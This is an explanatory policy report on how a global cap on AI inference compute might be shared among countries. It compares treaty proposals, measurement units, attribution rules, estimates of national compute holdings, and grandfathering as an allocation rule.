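# How a Global Cap on AI Inference Could Be Divided Among Countries

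## What is a global cap on AI inference, and has anyone proposed one?

A global cap on AI inference would be an agreement among governments to limit the total computing power the world spends on running AI models. Inference is the computation that an existing model uses to produce an output, such as when a person asks a chatbot a question or a program gives a model a task. Training comes earlier, when developers build the model by using very large amounts of data to adjust its parameters, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour. No cap on inference is in force. If governments agreed on one, they would also need a rule for dividing the total among countries.

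Training and inference both run on AI chips, processors designed for the arithmetic that models require. The usual reference point is the H100, made by the American company Nvidia. Scott Alexander's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, published on Astral Codex Ten, puts its price at $40,000, far above that of ordinary consumer hardware. Analysts convert other chips into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same computing performance. Operators install the chips in data centres, buildings with heavy power supplies and cooling. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, expects frontier training to need 5-gigawatt data centres in 2028, and inference to need a broad network of sites around the country. Treaty drafters work hard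 to distinguish training from inference because the same chips can often do both.

Inference can use as much computation as training. The common measure of computation is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single step of arithmetic. In *AI Cap-and-Trade*, Bornstein and Bedi (2026) estimate that the largest training runs use about 10²⁷ FLOP. They also estimate that a query of 750 tokens (words or pieces of words, in the question and answer combined) takes about 8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP on a model with half a trillion parameters. A company that handles 2.5 billion queries a day, their figure for OpenAI in 2025, would then use about 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP a year, which they round to 10²⁷ and call conservative. Unlike a training run, which happens once, inference uses computation every year, and the amount rises with use.

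Writers give several reasons for limiting inference as well as training. One is electricity. Bornstein and Bedi cite estimates of 0.24 to 0.34 watt-hours a query, which at 2.5 billion queries a day comes to a steady draw of only 25 to 35 megawatts. Anthropic expects American AI to need at least 50 gigawatts by 2028, so the electricity argument has to rest on much heavier uses than short chat queries. Another reason is that, if models can do skilled work, serving compute (the computing capacity used for inference) determines how much of that work a country can call on. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Alexander imagines the American economy growing at 150% a year and the Chinese at 100%. After ten years the American economy would have pulled ahead ninefold, enough to crush its rival. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* warns that a large stock of chips becomes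 dangerous if an agreement collapses, because the chips could then speed up a runaway cycle of AI systems improving AI systems. Economists also give a distributional reason. In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) include state-issued compute permits in their survey of ways to spread income that would otherwise go mostly to the owners of AI and other capital.

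### What the treaty proposals limit

Writing on AI treaties often uses the word "cap", but usually to mean a limit on the size of a single model. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* summarizes a treaty drafted by Andrea Miotti and a co-author. The treaty's main provision, a "global compute cap", is a ban on developing AI systems above an agreed threshold of computation. The cap is global because it applies everywhere. It stops developers from building a larger model but doesn't limit how many copies of a smaller one they run.

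The same holds for most of the later literature. Koopmanschap and Barten, of the Existential Risk Observatory, compared eight proposals for international AI agreements. Four focus on verification and do not specify thresholds. The other four, all from 2025, set numerical thresholds: *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* by Scher and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre. The table gives these thresholds as Koopmanschap and Barten report them.

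| Proposal | Ban on training above | Ban on processing speed above | Licensing or monitoring above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | – | – |
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP (10²³ for later modification of a model) | – | 10²² FLOP; 16 H100s |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10¹⁹ FLOP per second | 10²⁵ FLOP; 10¹⁷ FLOP per second |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁰ FLOP per second | 10²⁵ FLOP; 10¹⁸ FLOP per second |

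The speed limits come closest to capping inference, because running a model also requires a certain number of operations per second. One H100 performs 990 trillion operations per second, so 10¹⁹ FLOP per second corresponds to about 10,000 H100s and 10²⁰ to about 100,000. Both limits apply to a single system or installation, so a country could stay below them at every site and still build as many sites as it could afford. Neither could plausibly serve as a world total, because the world has about 20 million frontier AI chips, according to a count that Koopmanschap and Barten take from the research institute Epoch AI.

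Two of the eight proposals, one by Al Ramiah and colleagues and the other by Scher and colleagues, also include caps on chip production. These would hold down the number of chips in the world and so, indirectly, the total amount of inference. A production cap alone would still let the chips go to whoever paid the most.

If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* is a full treaty text, so it shows most clearly how inference would be treated. It comes from people associated with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit organisation that wants to halt work towards superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. The draft has the same training thresholds as Scher and colleagues. Members would have to place every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents, about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025, in a declared facility under continuous monitoring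 by a new international agency. The agency could slow the chips or the connections between them to "distinguish permitted inference from prohibited training". If its inspectors could not confidently tell the two apart, the operator would have to switch the chips off.

The draft's articles on training, chip consolidation and chip use set no national totals and no limit on inference that passes these checks. Chip sales between members carry a presumption of approval, while sales to non-members carry a presumption of denial. Whether a country could buy chips would therefore depend on its membership, and the number it could buy would depend on its budget.

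A treaty of this type would still provide many of the mechanisms that an inference cap needs. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, seven include a registry of where chips are, and five include reports on how operators use them. Hidden capacity is the weak point. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that outsiders can mostly find facilities of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more if nobody is trying to conceal them, but that smaller facilities are much harder to detect. They are concerned about a secret site large enough to train a dangerous model. Under a cap on total use, small undeclared sites would matter too, because each one would add to a country's use without being counted.

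*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, November 2026) proposes slowing the development of more capable models by changing how AI companies use their existing chips, including having them do more inference for the public. In the paper's illustrative figures, pacing reduces capabilities research from 66% of a company's compute to 20% and raises the share used to serve customers from about a fifth to 51%. The paper calls serving customers "external inference" and distinguishes it from "internal inference", which a company runs for its own purposes, such as coding agents that help its researchers. Internal inference that helps build better models counts as capabilities research.

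The distinction would also matter for a cap. If a cap covered only external inference, a company could keep its best models for internal use and stay outside the limit. If it covered all inference, Dean and Larsen's reallocation would use up the cap faster, and governments that wanted both policies would have to allow for that when setting the cap. Both policies depend on knowing what chips are being used for. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, proposes regular company reports that outside auditors would check. Dean and Larsen think strong auditing could limit the error to about 6%, even against companies that try to cheat. That may be accurate enough for slowing research, but it is a bigger problem when dividing a world total. If one country held half the cap, a 6% error in its accounts would equal 3% of the total, more than most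 countries could expect to receive under a division by population.

### The nearest design: Plan A

The closest thing to a worldwide cap on inference is "Plan A", which the AI Futures Project set out in *AI 2040*, published in July 2026. The group's forecasters include Daniel Kokotajlo, Larsen, Dean and Lifland. They wrote the plan as a year-by-year scenario and describe it as primarily a recommendation. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence, and the world delays superintelligence until 2040.

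Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, explains the mechanism on Astral Codex Ten. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips and locate the existing ones. The forecasters think the governments could find 98.5% of the existing chips. The chips are moved into licensed data centres that each side's auditors can inspect. Companies keep training and selling models there, under a ceiling on capabilities that both countries raise at the same rate. In the mid-2030s, the two countries pause at systems about as capable as the best human experts.

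At that point, the main thing left to limit is how much AI is running. Very large numbers of expert-level systems are at work, and the economy grows at an unprecedented rate, about 85% by 2032–33 in the summary by Rodriguez and Cox. Governments respond by holding growth to one doubling a year through "compute cap-and-trade", in which they fix the amount of computing capacity and let permit holders trade their permits. Antoine Buteau's *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast* describes the first step as an auction in which governments sell permits for new compute and robots and use the proceeds to fund a citizens' dividend, a regular payment to each person. The dividend is meant to replace wages, since only 8% of Americans still have jobs by 2036–37. Its value tracks the amount of compute. Alexander gives $25,000 per person a year at the start in 2033 and $1.6 million in 2035, and the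 notes to the podcast *Buying Into the Singularity* give $10 million by 2040. These sums depend entirely on the scenario's growth forecasts.

Plan A thus limits how fast the total may rise but lets it become very large. Forethought reports that compute in the scenario grows about a hundredfold between 2033 and 2040, or about 1.9-fold a year, close to the permitted doubling. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that world AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, so the ceiling would hold growth below its recent rate. The permits cover computing capacity for every use, including inference. This avoids the problem of telling inference from training, but it makes Plan A a cap on compute as a whole.

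The published accounts give little detail on how the cap would be divided among countries. The United States and China run the system. Other countries join later as what Alexander calls "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers", and agree to follow the rules in return for data centres on their territory, access to the AI systems and a share of future AI wealth. Alexander gives no figure or formula for that share. He adds that these countries' consent is not strictly necessary, because none of them could do much with AI by itself. One of the plan's authors, replying to the critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, called the proposal "relatively structureless" and said that nations would have to handle matters case by case. This lack of detail becomes important once governments have to agree on a rule.

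Even with the auction, countries would have to agree on a division. If each government sells permits to companies, someone must first decide how many each government gets to sell. If a single world body runs the sale, governments must divide the revenue instead. A growth limit applied to each country separately would preserve current shares if every country grew as fast as allowed. For example, if each doubled its compute every year, a country with 1% of the world total would still have 1% at the end of the decade. Present holdings would then determine how the cap was divided, without anyone having argued that they should.

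### The division problem

The problem has a simple form. Let C be the cap, the world's total permitted serving compute in a given year, and let s_i be the national share of country i, the fraction of C that it may use. The shares sum to 1:

s_1 + s_2 + … + s_n = 1

Each country then receives permits in proportion to its share:

permits for country i = s_i × C

A permit is the right to use one unit of serving compute for a set period, such as one H100-equivalent for a year. For example, if the cap were 20 million H100-equivalents, a country with a 5% share would receive 1 million permits. If governments doubled the cap and kept the shares the same, it would receive 2 million. Raising the cap, C, can therefore give every country more compute, but raising one country's share, s_i, always lowers some other country's. Before using the formula, governments would also have to agree on what a unit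 is and which country's share it counts against. In Plan A, American data centres end up in Mongolia, and somebody would have to decide whose share they use.

Four rules for setting s_i recur in agreements on other scarce quantities. Grandfathering sets each country's share in proportion to its capacity in a chosen base year. Equal per-capita allocation sets shares in proportion to population, and GDP-weighted allocation sets them in proportion to economic output. Need-based allocation gives larger shares to countries with greater unmet need, so governments must first agree on how to measure it.

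## What would be counted, and which countries hold it now?

A country's share can depend greatly on which unit is used and which country each unit is counted against. China holds about 5% of the world's AI compute measured in H100-equivalents and 11.5% measured in gigawatts, according to Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to a scenario about Europe's place in AI. Published estimates of countries' holdings disagree because analysts count different things and assign them to countries in different ways.

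### Choosing a unit

Installed chips are the easiest thing to inspect. An inspector can count them, note the model and convert the total into H100-equivalents without seeing what anyone runs on them. One way to convert is by Total Processing Performance, which is a chip's trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. An H100 working with 16-bit numbers scores about 15,800. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, counts only chips that score at least 4,000, about a quarter of an H100's score, and that also pass a test of performance per unit of chip area. A cap would need a similar floor, which would give operators a reason to buy chips just below it.

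The score measures arithmetic, but memory and the connections between chips often limit inference speed. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that capacity for agentic inference, in which a model works through a long task in many steps, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of compute could therefore support almost 1.8 times as much agentic work as a year before. If governments froze the cap in H100-equivalents and the next year brought the same gain, the world could run nearly 80% more agents without anyone exceeding a limit. Most of the gain would go to countries that could buy the newest chips, so two countries with equal shares could end up with very different amounts of service.

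Permits could instead be counted in chip-hours, which would suit chips that switch between jobs. A permit for one H100-equivalent for a year would become 8,760 hours of use. A company that trained models on 1,000 H100s for nine months and served customers for three would need permits for a quarter of the hours, whereas a count of installed chips would have to treat all 1,000 as serving compute or none of them. But somebody would have to check what each chip was doing, and companies would have a reason to record serving as training. The two are also hard to separate, because much training now consists of a model generating attempts at a task, which a program then scores, and generating those attempts is the same computation as inference. Idle chips would need no permits, so a country could lawfully build up a reserve far larger than its share, the kind of stockpile that worries Forethought.

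Governments could instead count the operations that the chips perform. A model with a tenth as many parameters needs roughly a tenth of the operations to answer the same query, so an operations cap would reward developers of small, efficient models, who could answer more queries with the same permits. But inspectors can't see operations from outside the building, so they would have to rely on meters inside the chips or on company reports. The treaty would also need to weight operations by precision, because a chip can do more 8-bit operations than 16-bit ones in the same time.

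Tokens are the unit closest to what users receive, and companies already bill for them, but they are a poor measure of computation. A token from a very large model counts the same as a token from one that runs on a phone. The same sentence also takes more tokens in some languages than in others, so a token cap would give some populations less service per permit. And a good deal of inference produces no text. At Meta, AI chips also run the recommender systems that choose which posts and advertisements people see. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites outside estimates that these systems and frontier AI each took about half of the company's AI compute in mid-2025. A token cap would miss almost all of the recommender half, while a cap on installed chips would count Instagram's feed and chatbots against the same limit.

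Utilities already meter electricity, but a fixed limit on it would allow more compute as chips become more efficient. Epoch AI converts OpenAI's 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 into about 100,000 H100-equivalents, and its 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 into about 1.7 million. That is 2 kilowatts per H100-equivalent in 2023 and 1.1 in 2025, so the same amount of electricity would have supported almost 80% more compute after two years. Counting electricity instead of H100-equivalents would more than double China's share if shares followed present holdings, according to Europe 2031's figures. It would hurt China if shares followed population, because China's chips do less computing per megawatt.

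Installed H100-equivalents are the most workable unit for a first division of the cap, because inspectors can check hardware and most published estimates already use this unit. Parties to the treaty could revise the H100 conversion table as chips change, and could give memory more weight if the aim is to limit inference in particular. Figures below are in H100-equivalents unless otherwise stated.

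### One data centre, three possible countries

The attribution rule determines which country a unit of compute is counted against. For example, if an American cloud company runs a data centre in Malaysia with 100,000 H100-equivalents, and everyone who uses it lives in India, the compute could be counted against the United States, Malaysia or India.

| Attribution rule | Country that needs the permits | What inspectors must know |
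|---|---|---|
| Where the chip stands | Malaysia | The number and location of chips |
| Who operates the chip | United States | Who owns and controls the equipment |
| Where the user is | India | Where each request comes from |

The choice matters most to small countries. Malaysia has about 0.4% of the world's people and India almost 18%. If governments divided a cap of 50 million H100-equivalents by population, this one site would use nearly half of Malaysia's permits but only about 1% of India's.

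Charging by location fits the treaty drafts best, because their registries and inspections already track chips. But it would be hard to administer in the countries where much of the new capacity is going. Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told parliament that the authorities lacked proper records of who buys advanced chips in the country, and the government asked Washington for a list of importers, according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026). Trade records also have large gaps. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Under a location rule, the $3.2 billion of equipment missing from Malaysia's export records could still count against Malaysia after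 it had left, or count against no country at all.

The location rule also makes the host country use its permits to serve users in other countries. Malaysia could refuse the data centre, or it could charge the cloud company for using Malaysia's permits. Either way, countries with land and power but few permits would become less attractive places to build.

Charging by operator would be simpler to audit, because a few companies own most of the chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. In the example, the United States would need permits for service its residents don't use, while Malaysia and India would need none. A country without a cloud industry would have little use for its permits, even if a fair formula gave it many, unless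 it could transfer them.

The word "operator" needs a definition too. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* tracks ownership rather than use, and most frontier developers do not own the chips that train and run their models. Anthropic, for example, rents from Amazon and Google, and in 2026 agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre built by the rival developer xAI. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers, on computers that OpenAI doesn't control. These companies are all American, so the inference would count against the United States' share whichever of them was defined as the operator. But if a Chinese developer rented from an American cloud in Malaysia, or an American company ran chips owned by a Saudi fund, the definition would determine which country's share the inference counted against.

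*AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) assigns each activity in the AI supply chain both to the country where the company has its headquarters and to the country where the work takes place. The two counts can differ widely. Swiss companies hold nine positions in the chain, while activity in Switzerland accounts for one. Vietnam has one position through its companies and four through activity on its territory. Liu and Turobov add that neither headquarters nor location alone establishes government control. A government can regulate a building on its soil without being able to order the foreign company inside to serve local users, and a company's home government may struggle to inspect a building abroad.

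Counting inference against the user's country comes closest to tracking who benefits. India would need permits for service to Indians wherever the chips were, and Malaysia could host data centres for foreign users without using up its share. Providers would have to record where requests come from, which raises privacy problems, and users could easily evade the rule by routing traffic through another country. Business use is even harder to assign to a country. If an Indian firm uses a model to handle support calls for an American bank, the request comes from India but the bank's customers are in the United States. Agents that work for days for a multinational company may have no clear user location.

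American export policy already mixes these ideas. In November 2026 Washington moved to tighten chip restrictions on Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand to close a loophole that Chinese firms had used, as CNA's *Why is the US targeting Southeast Asia* (2026) explains. These chips are outside China, but the concern is who uses them. In its April 2026 work on smuggling, Epoch AI counted only chips that physically entered China and excluded foreign cloud computing rented by Chinese customers, which American rules then generally permitted. A location rule would count that rented compute toward Malaysia or Singapore, while a user rule would count it toward China. The United States can also decide how many chips reach Malaysia, whichever country needs the permits for them, and no attribution rule captures that control.

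All governments would have to use the same rule. If Malaysia counted by location and the United States by operator, both would count the chips in the example as their own, and if the rules were swapped, neither would. The reference table below counts compute by where the chip is located, because the best available national estimates track chips by destination.

### How much compute each country holds

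All the main estimates put the United States far ahead and China second, but they come from different methods and dates.

| Estimate | What it counts | United States | China | Europe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Compute delivered since 2022, from customs and production data | 72% | About 10% | – |
| Epoch AI, cited by the Carnegie Endowment | Known advanced clusters, May 2025 | Almost 75% | – | – |
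| Europe 2031, in H100-equivalents | China's current compute, based on chip ownership | – | About 5% | – |
| Europe 2031, in gigawatts | China's ownership and European data centres | – | 11.5% | About 5% |

The 72% figure is based on customs records. Nearly all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwan for packaging, the step in which a manufacturer assembles the finished chip, so Taiwanese trade data can show where they go next. 何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, a Taiwanese news report on the data, puts the American share of new compute in the first half of 2026 higher, at 78%. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips but 10% of their computing performance, so its average chip is about half as powerful as the average chip elsewhere. The report attributes the gap to China's reliance on weaker chips and to export controls.

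A second method counts known data centres or clusters. *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, a 2025 paper from Epoch AI and academic partners, presents a dataset of this kind. *The Compute Coalition*, a 2026 Carnegie Endowment paper by Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, cites Epoch AI's cluster data for its figure of almost three-quarters on American soil. It also reports that all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together appear to have less computing power than one American campus, which Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana. Australia, Italy and South Korea had no major publicly known sites in operation.

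Such counts miss whatever owners don't announce. Federal Reserve (2026) staff, who used Epoch AI's data, treated the Chinese figures as lower bounds because they include only verified systems and outsiders know little about Chinese computing infrastructure. Lists of large sites also leave out most compute. The more than 60 very large data centres on Epoch AI's July 2026 list, three of them in China, hold about 27% of deployed compute, according to *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026). A country whose chips are spread across many medium-sized buildings would appear on such a list to have less compute than it does.

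Smuggling could explain much of the difference between the two Chinese figures in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimated that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000, roughly a third of all the compute in the country. At the median, China's total would be about 2 million, or 10% of the roughly 20 million that chip companies had sold worldwide. Without the smuggled chips, its share would be about 7%, close to Europe 2031's 5%. With everything else held fixed, China's share would be 8% at the low end of the smuggling range and 15% at the high end. A government negotiating a base year would have good reason to argue over that range, and China would face an awkward choice between claiming the chips to increase its share and denying that it had them.

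*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, a two-part project by the newsletter ChinaTalk, checks the supply figures against demand. One part adds up the chips that China could have obtained by every route, and the other estimates how much compute Chinese companies need to train and serve their models. A treaty body could use the same check, since a country that serves far more AI than its declared chips allow probably has undeclared ones, at home or abroad.

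If compute were attributed to the operator's country, the American share would be slightly higher than it is by location. The five big companies own 71% of the world's compute, and the roughly 550,000 H100-equivalents at xAI's two Memphis sites add about 3%. Specialist American cloud firms such as CoreWeave would add more. Host countries would be affected more than the United States, because the foreign-owned data centres on their territory would no longer count towards their totals.

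### How fast the total is growing

World capacity is growing so quickly that a base year soon goes out of date. Epoch AI estimates that companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, triple the total a year earlier. About 16 million of these were running if installation takes three months, or about 12 million if it takes six. Under a cap, a country that had just received a large order would want the base year to include chips it had not yet installed.

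Growth seems to have slowed since then. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* reports that the compute sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. This differs from Emberson's figure of 3.3-fold a year since 2022 because it measures growth in new capacity rather than total capacity. But if new capacity keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, growth in total capacity will settle at the same rate.

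By mid-2026 the total had probably passed 40 million. Liang's figures put 12 million H100-equivalents, or 27% of the world's deployed compute, in the largest sites, which implies a world total of about 44 million, although the list includes some sites still under construction. If the end-2025 total of 20 million grows by 2.5 to 3 times over the year, the world will have 50 to 60 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026. On that basis, 1% of the world total is now at least half a million H100-equivalents.

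Europe 2031 projects that world AI capacity will rise from about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026 to around 370 in 2031. It expects shortages in the chip supply chain to slow annual growth from about 2.2-fold to 1.25-fold. The AI Futures Project's April 2025 forecast was steeper, at 435 gigawatts by 2030. Under either forecast, today's stock would be a small part of the total within a few years, and the countries that received the next five years of chips would hold most of the world's capacity.

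Forecasters disagree about which countries those will be. Europe 2031 projects that China's share, measured in power, will rise to about 15% by 2031 and that the American share will end a little below 70%. The customs data for 2026 instead show a growing share of new compute going to the United States. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce less than 4% as much compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only about 1% as much by 2028 if it has no access to foreign memory. To reach 15%, China would need far more imported or smuggled chips or a breakthrough in domestic manufacturing, although measuring in gigawatts could account for part of the increase, because less efficient chips use more power for the same compute.

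### From total compute to serving compute

All these figures cover AI chips in general, because nobody publishes reliable national figures for inference alone. Even for individual companies, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* gives a single estimate for research, training and inference together, so total AI compute has to stand in for inference compute.

The substitution is harmless only if every country devotes the same fraction of its chips to inference. Let K_i be the total AI compute in country i and f_i the fraction of it used for inference. The country's share of the world's serving compute is then:

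share of serving compute = (K_i × f_i) / (K_1 × f_1 + K_2 × f_2 + … + K_n × f_n)

If every country used the same fraction of its compute for inference, its share of inference compute would equal its share of total compute. The fraction probably varies, because the companies with the largest research programmes are concentrated in the United States, while many smaller countries mainly run models that others have trained. Suppose the United States has 72% of all compute and uses 40% of it for inference, while the rest of the world uses 60% of its own. The American share of inference compute would then be 63%, nine points lower than its share of total compute. American negotiators who wanted shares based on present holdings would therefore benefit from counting all AI chips, while most other governments would benefit from counting only inference.

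### The reference table

The table sets the cap, C, at 100 units, equal to today's world total, so a country's compute in units is also its percentage of that total. Other columns give its percentage of world population and of world GDP, with GDP measured first at market exchange rates and then at purchasing power parity (PPP), which adjusts for the lower prices in poorer countries. The last column gives real economic growth.

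| Country or region | Compute today | Alternative compute | Population | GDP, market rates | GDP, PPP | GDP growth, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 72 | 69 | 4.2 | 26.1 | 14.8 | 2% |
| China | 10 | 15 | 17.2 | 16.6 | 19.7 | 5% |
| European Union | 4 | 4 | 5.5 | 18.0 | 14.1 | 1.5% |
| India | 1 | 1.3 | 17.8 | 3.5 | 8.5 | 6.5% |
| Saudi Arabia and UAE | 1 | 2.3 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 4% |
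| Sub-Saharan Africa | 0.1 | 0.1 | 15.5 | 1.8 | 3.3 | 4% |
| Rest of the world | 11.9 | 8.3 | 39.2 | 32.4 | 37.8 | 2.5% |
| World | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 3% |

One unit in the "compute today" column is about 300 megawatts, or 1% of the 30 gigawatts that existed at the start of 2026. Only the American and Chinese entries are direct estimates, both from Epoch AI's customs data. Europe 2031 gives 5% for the whole of Europe, and subtracting an allowance for Britain, Norway and Switzerland leaves 4 units for the EU. The entries for India, the two Gulf states and sub-Saharan Africa are assumptions made for the calculation. The entry for the rest of the world, which includes Japan, Britain, South Korea, Canada and Malaysia, is the remainder.

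The population and GDP columns give approximate figures for 2025, in line with United Nations and International Monetary Fund estimates. The growth rates are economic growth rates, because no comparable set of national rates exists for AI compute. They are rounded, and the rate for the rest of the world is a rough residual. Compute can grow much more abruptly than an economy, since a country with almost none can multiply its total tenfold with one new data centre.

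The alternative column shows how much the figures depend on the date and the unit. It uses Europe 2031's default projection for 2031 in gigawatts, scaled to 100 units. The Indian and Gulf entries assume that all the gigawatt-scale projects on Europe 2031's list go ahead: 5 gigawatts in India, 5 in the UAE and 3.5 in Saudi Arabia, out of a world total of about 373. The EU entry keeps the same allowance for non-members, and sub-Saharan Africa stays at its assumed 0.1. Part of the fall in the rest of the world's share comes from combining two sources, because Epoch AI's figures leave a larger share for countries outside the United States, China and Europe than Europe 2031 projects even for 2031.

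The American figure barely changes between the two columns, while China's rises by half and the Gulf states' more than doubles. Measurement errors also matter most for small holders. If India really had 2 units rather than 1, its share would double, while taking the extra unit from the United States would lower the American share by less than 1.5 percent of its value.

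## What if countries keep the shares they already have?

Under grandfathering, if h_i is the capacity that country i held in the base year, its national share is:

s_i = h_i / (h_1 + h_2 + … + h_n)

*Multiscale Orientation Values for Biodiversity, Climate and Water* (2024) uses the same formula to divide a global environmental budget, with a country's current environmental pressure in place of compute. Bornstein and Bedi's *AI Cap-and-Trade* gives a version for companies, in which each company receives its historical level multiplied by a factor between 0 and 1. For countries, that factor would be the cap divided by the base-year total, so a cap 10% below that total would cut every country's level by 10%.

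With 2026 as the base year, the formula gives the figures in the "compute today" column of the reference table. Under a cap of 50 million H100-equivalents, the United States would get 36 million permits, about one for every ten residents. India would get 500,000, or one for every 2,900 people, and sub-Saharan Africa would get 50,000, or one for every 25,000.

### How much the base year matters

Even growth as fast as that of recent years would not affect the division if every country grew at the same rate. A share changes only when a country grows faster or slower than the world:

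share a year later = share now × (country's growth factor / world's growth factor)

When the world's stock of AI chips triples in a year, two-thirds of the chips in place at the end of that year arrived during it. A base-year count therefore mostly reflects which countries received chips recently.

The table below shows the effect of shifting the base year by up to two years in either direction. The growth factors are assumptions, chosen so that the world total roughly triples each year and, as recent data suggest, the American share rises and the Chinese share falls. China's share was 15% in Epoch AI's May 2025 cluster data and about 10% in the later customs-based estimate, though the two methods differ.

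| Country or region | Assumed yearly growth | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 3.1-fold | 63.8 | 68.4 | 72 | 74.5 | 75.5 |
| China | 2.2-fold | 17.6 | 13.4 | 10 | 7.3 | 5.3 |
| European Union | 3-fold | 3.8 | 3.9 | 4 | 4.0 | 3.9 |
| India | 4-fold | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Saudi Arabia and UAE | 6-fold | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | 2.0 | 3.9 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 3-fold | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
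| Rest of the world | 2.7-fold | 13.9 | 13.0 | 11.9 | 10.7 | 9.5 |

On these assumptions, the United States gains from a late base year and China from an early one. The Gulf states' share rises about sixteenfold between the 2024 and 2028 columns.

An early base year also gives some countries too few permits for the chips they have and others too many. If governments set the cap at the 2026 total but used 2024 shares, the Gulf states would have to switch off about three-quarters of their chips or find permits for them elsewhere. China would receive 17.6 units of permits for 10 units of chips.

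The definition of capacity can matter even more than the date. TRG Datacenters' *The World's Top AI Superpowers in 2025* (2025), a ranking that draws on Epoch AI's list of clusters, lists 39.7 million H100-equivalents for the United States. Voronoi (2025) gives nearly the same figure for the United States and more than 23 million for the UAE. The world had around 20 million at about that time, so these totals must include unbuilt sites. A treaty that counted such sites would give the UAE more than a quarter of the cap.

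### Why governments might want it, and who would object

The most practical argument for grandfathering is that it can let every country keep all its chips running. If the cap equals the current total, any division other than the current one leaves at least one country with fewer permits than chips. At the $30,000 per H100 that Bornstein and Bedi use, each unit in the reference table represents about $15 billion of chips, not counting buildings and power. AI companies' capital spending is approaching $1 trillion a year, and they invested expecting to use what they built.

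*The effects of fair allocation principles on energy system model designs* (2024) describes the same reasoning for emissions, that sudden, radical change is unjust to people whose livelihoods depend on established activity. Grandfathering also needs only one number per country, although China's number would be hard to settle.

Grandfathering could also help win the consent of the United States, which would have to give up less than under the other rules. An agreement without the United States would leave 72% of the world's compute outside the cap.

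The objection to keeping current shares is that it rewards countries for having built up compute early. *A price on warming with a supply chain directed market* (2020) warns that free emission permits entrench the companies that receive them, giving them windfall profits and an advantage over new entrants. Fixed national shares would have a similar effect. Suppose governments doubled the cap every year for five years. India's permits would rise from 500,000 to 16 million and America's from 36 million to more than 1.1 billion, but the average American would still have about 300 times as much serving compute as the average Indian. A country with almost no compute could not run its first large data centre without another country's permits.

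### Do the arguments about emissions apply to compute?

Philosophers have disputed for years whether past emissions should entitle a country to emit more in future. Simon Caney, a critic, defines grandfathering as a rule that bases an actor's fair share on its past share and gives it the rights for free. Knight (2012), in *What is grandfathering?*, calls this the strong version and rejects it because it would deny poor countries the development they require to meet basic needs.

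Caney has also written that grandfathering "seems perverse". Knight (2013), in *Moderate Emissions Grandfathering*, thinks this is too harsh. He defends a moderate version, in which high past emissions are one reason among several to give a country a larger share. He imagines two equally rich parties: High, which emits 10 tonnes, and Low, which emits 5. Their combined emissions must fall to 10 tonnes. If they split this equally, High must cut 5 tonnes and Low none. If High gets 6 tonnes and Low gets 4, High must cut 4 and Low 1. Knight thinks the second split does less total harm, because the people of High have arranged their lives around emitting.

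He then adds a third party, Poor, with a stronger claim than High or Low. Poor might receive 6 of 10 tonnes if it shared them with High, and 7 if it shared them with Low. Past use still counts, but less than poverty. In practice, Knight would first give poor countries what they need for development and use grandfathering mainly to divide the rest among rich countries.

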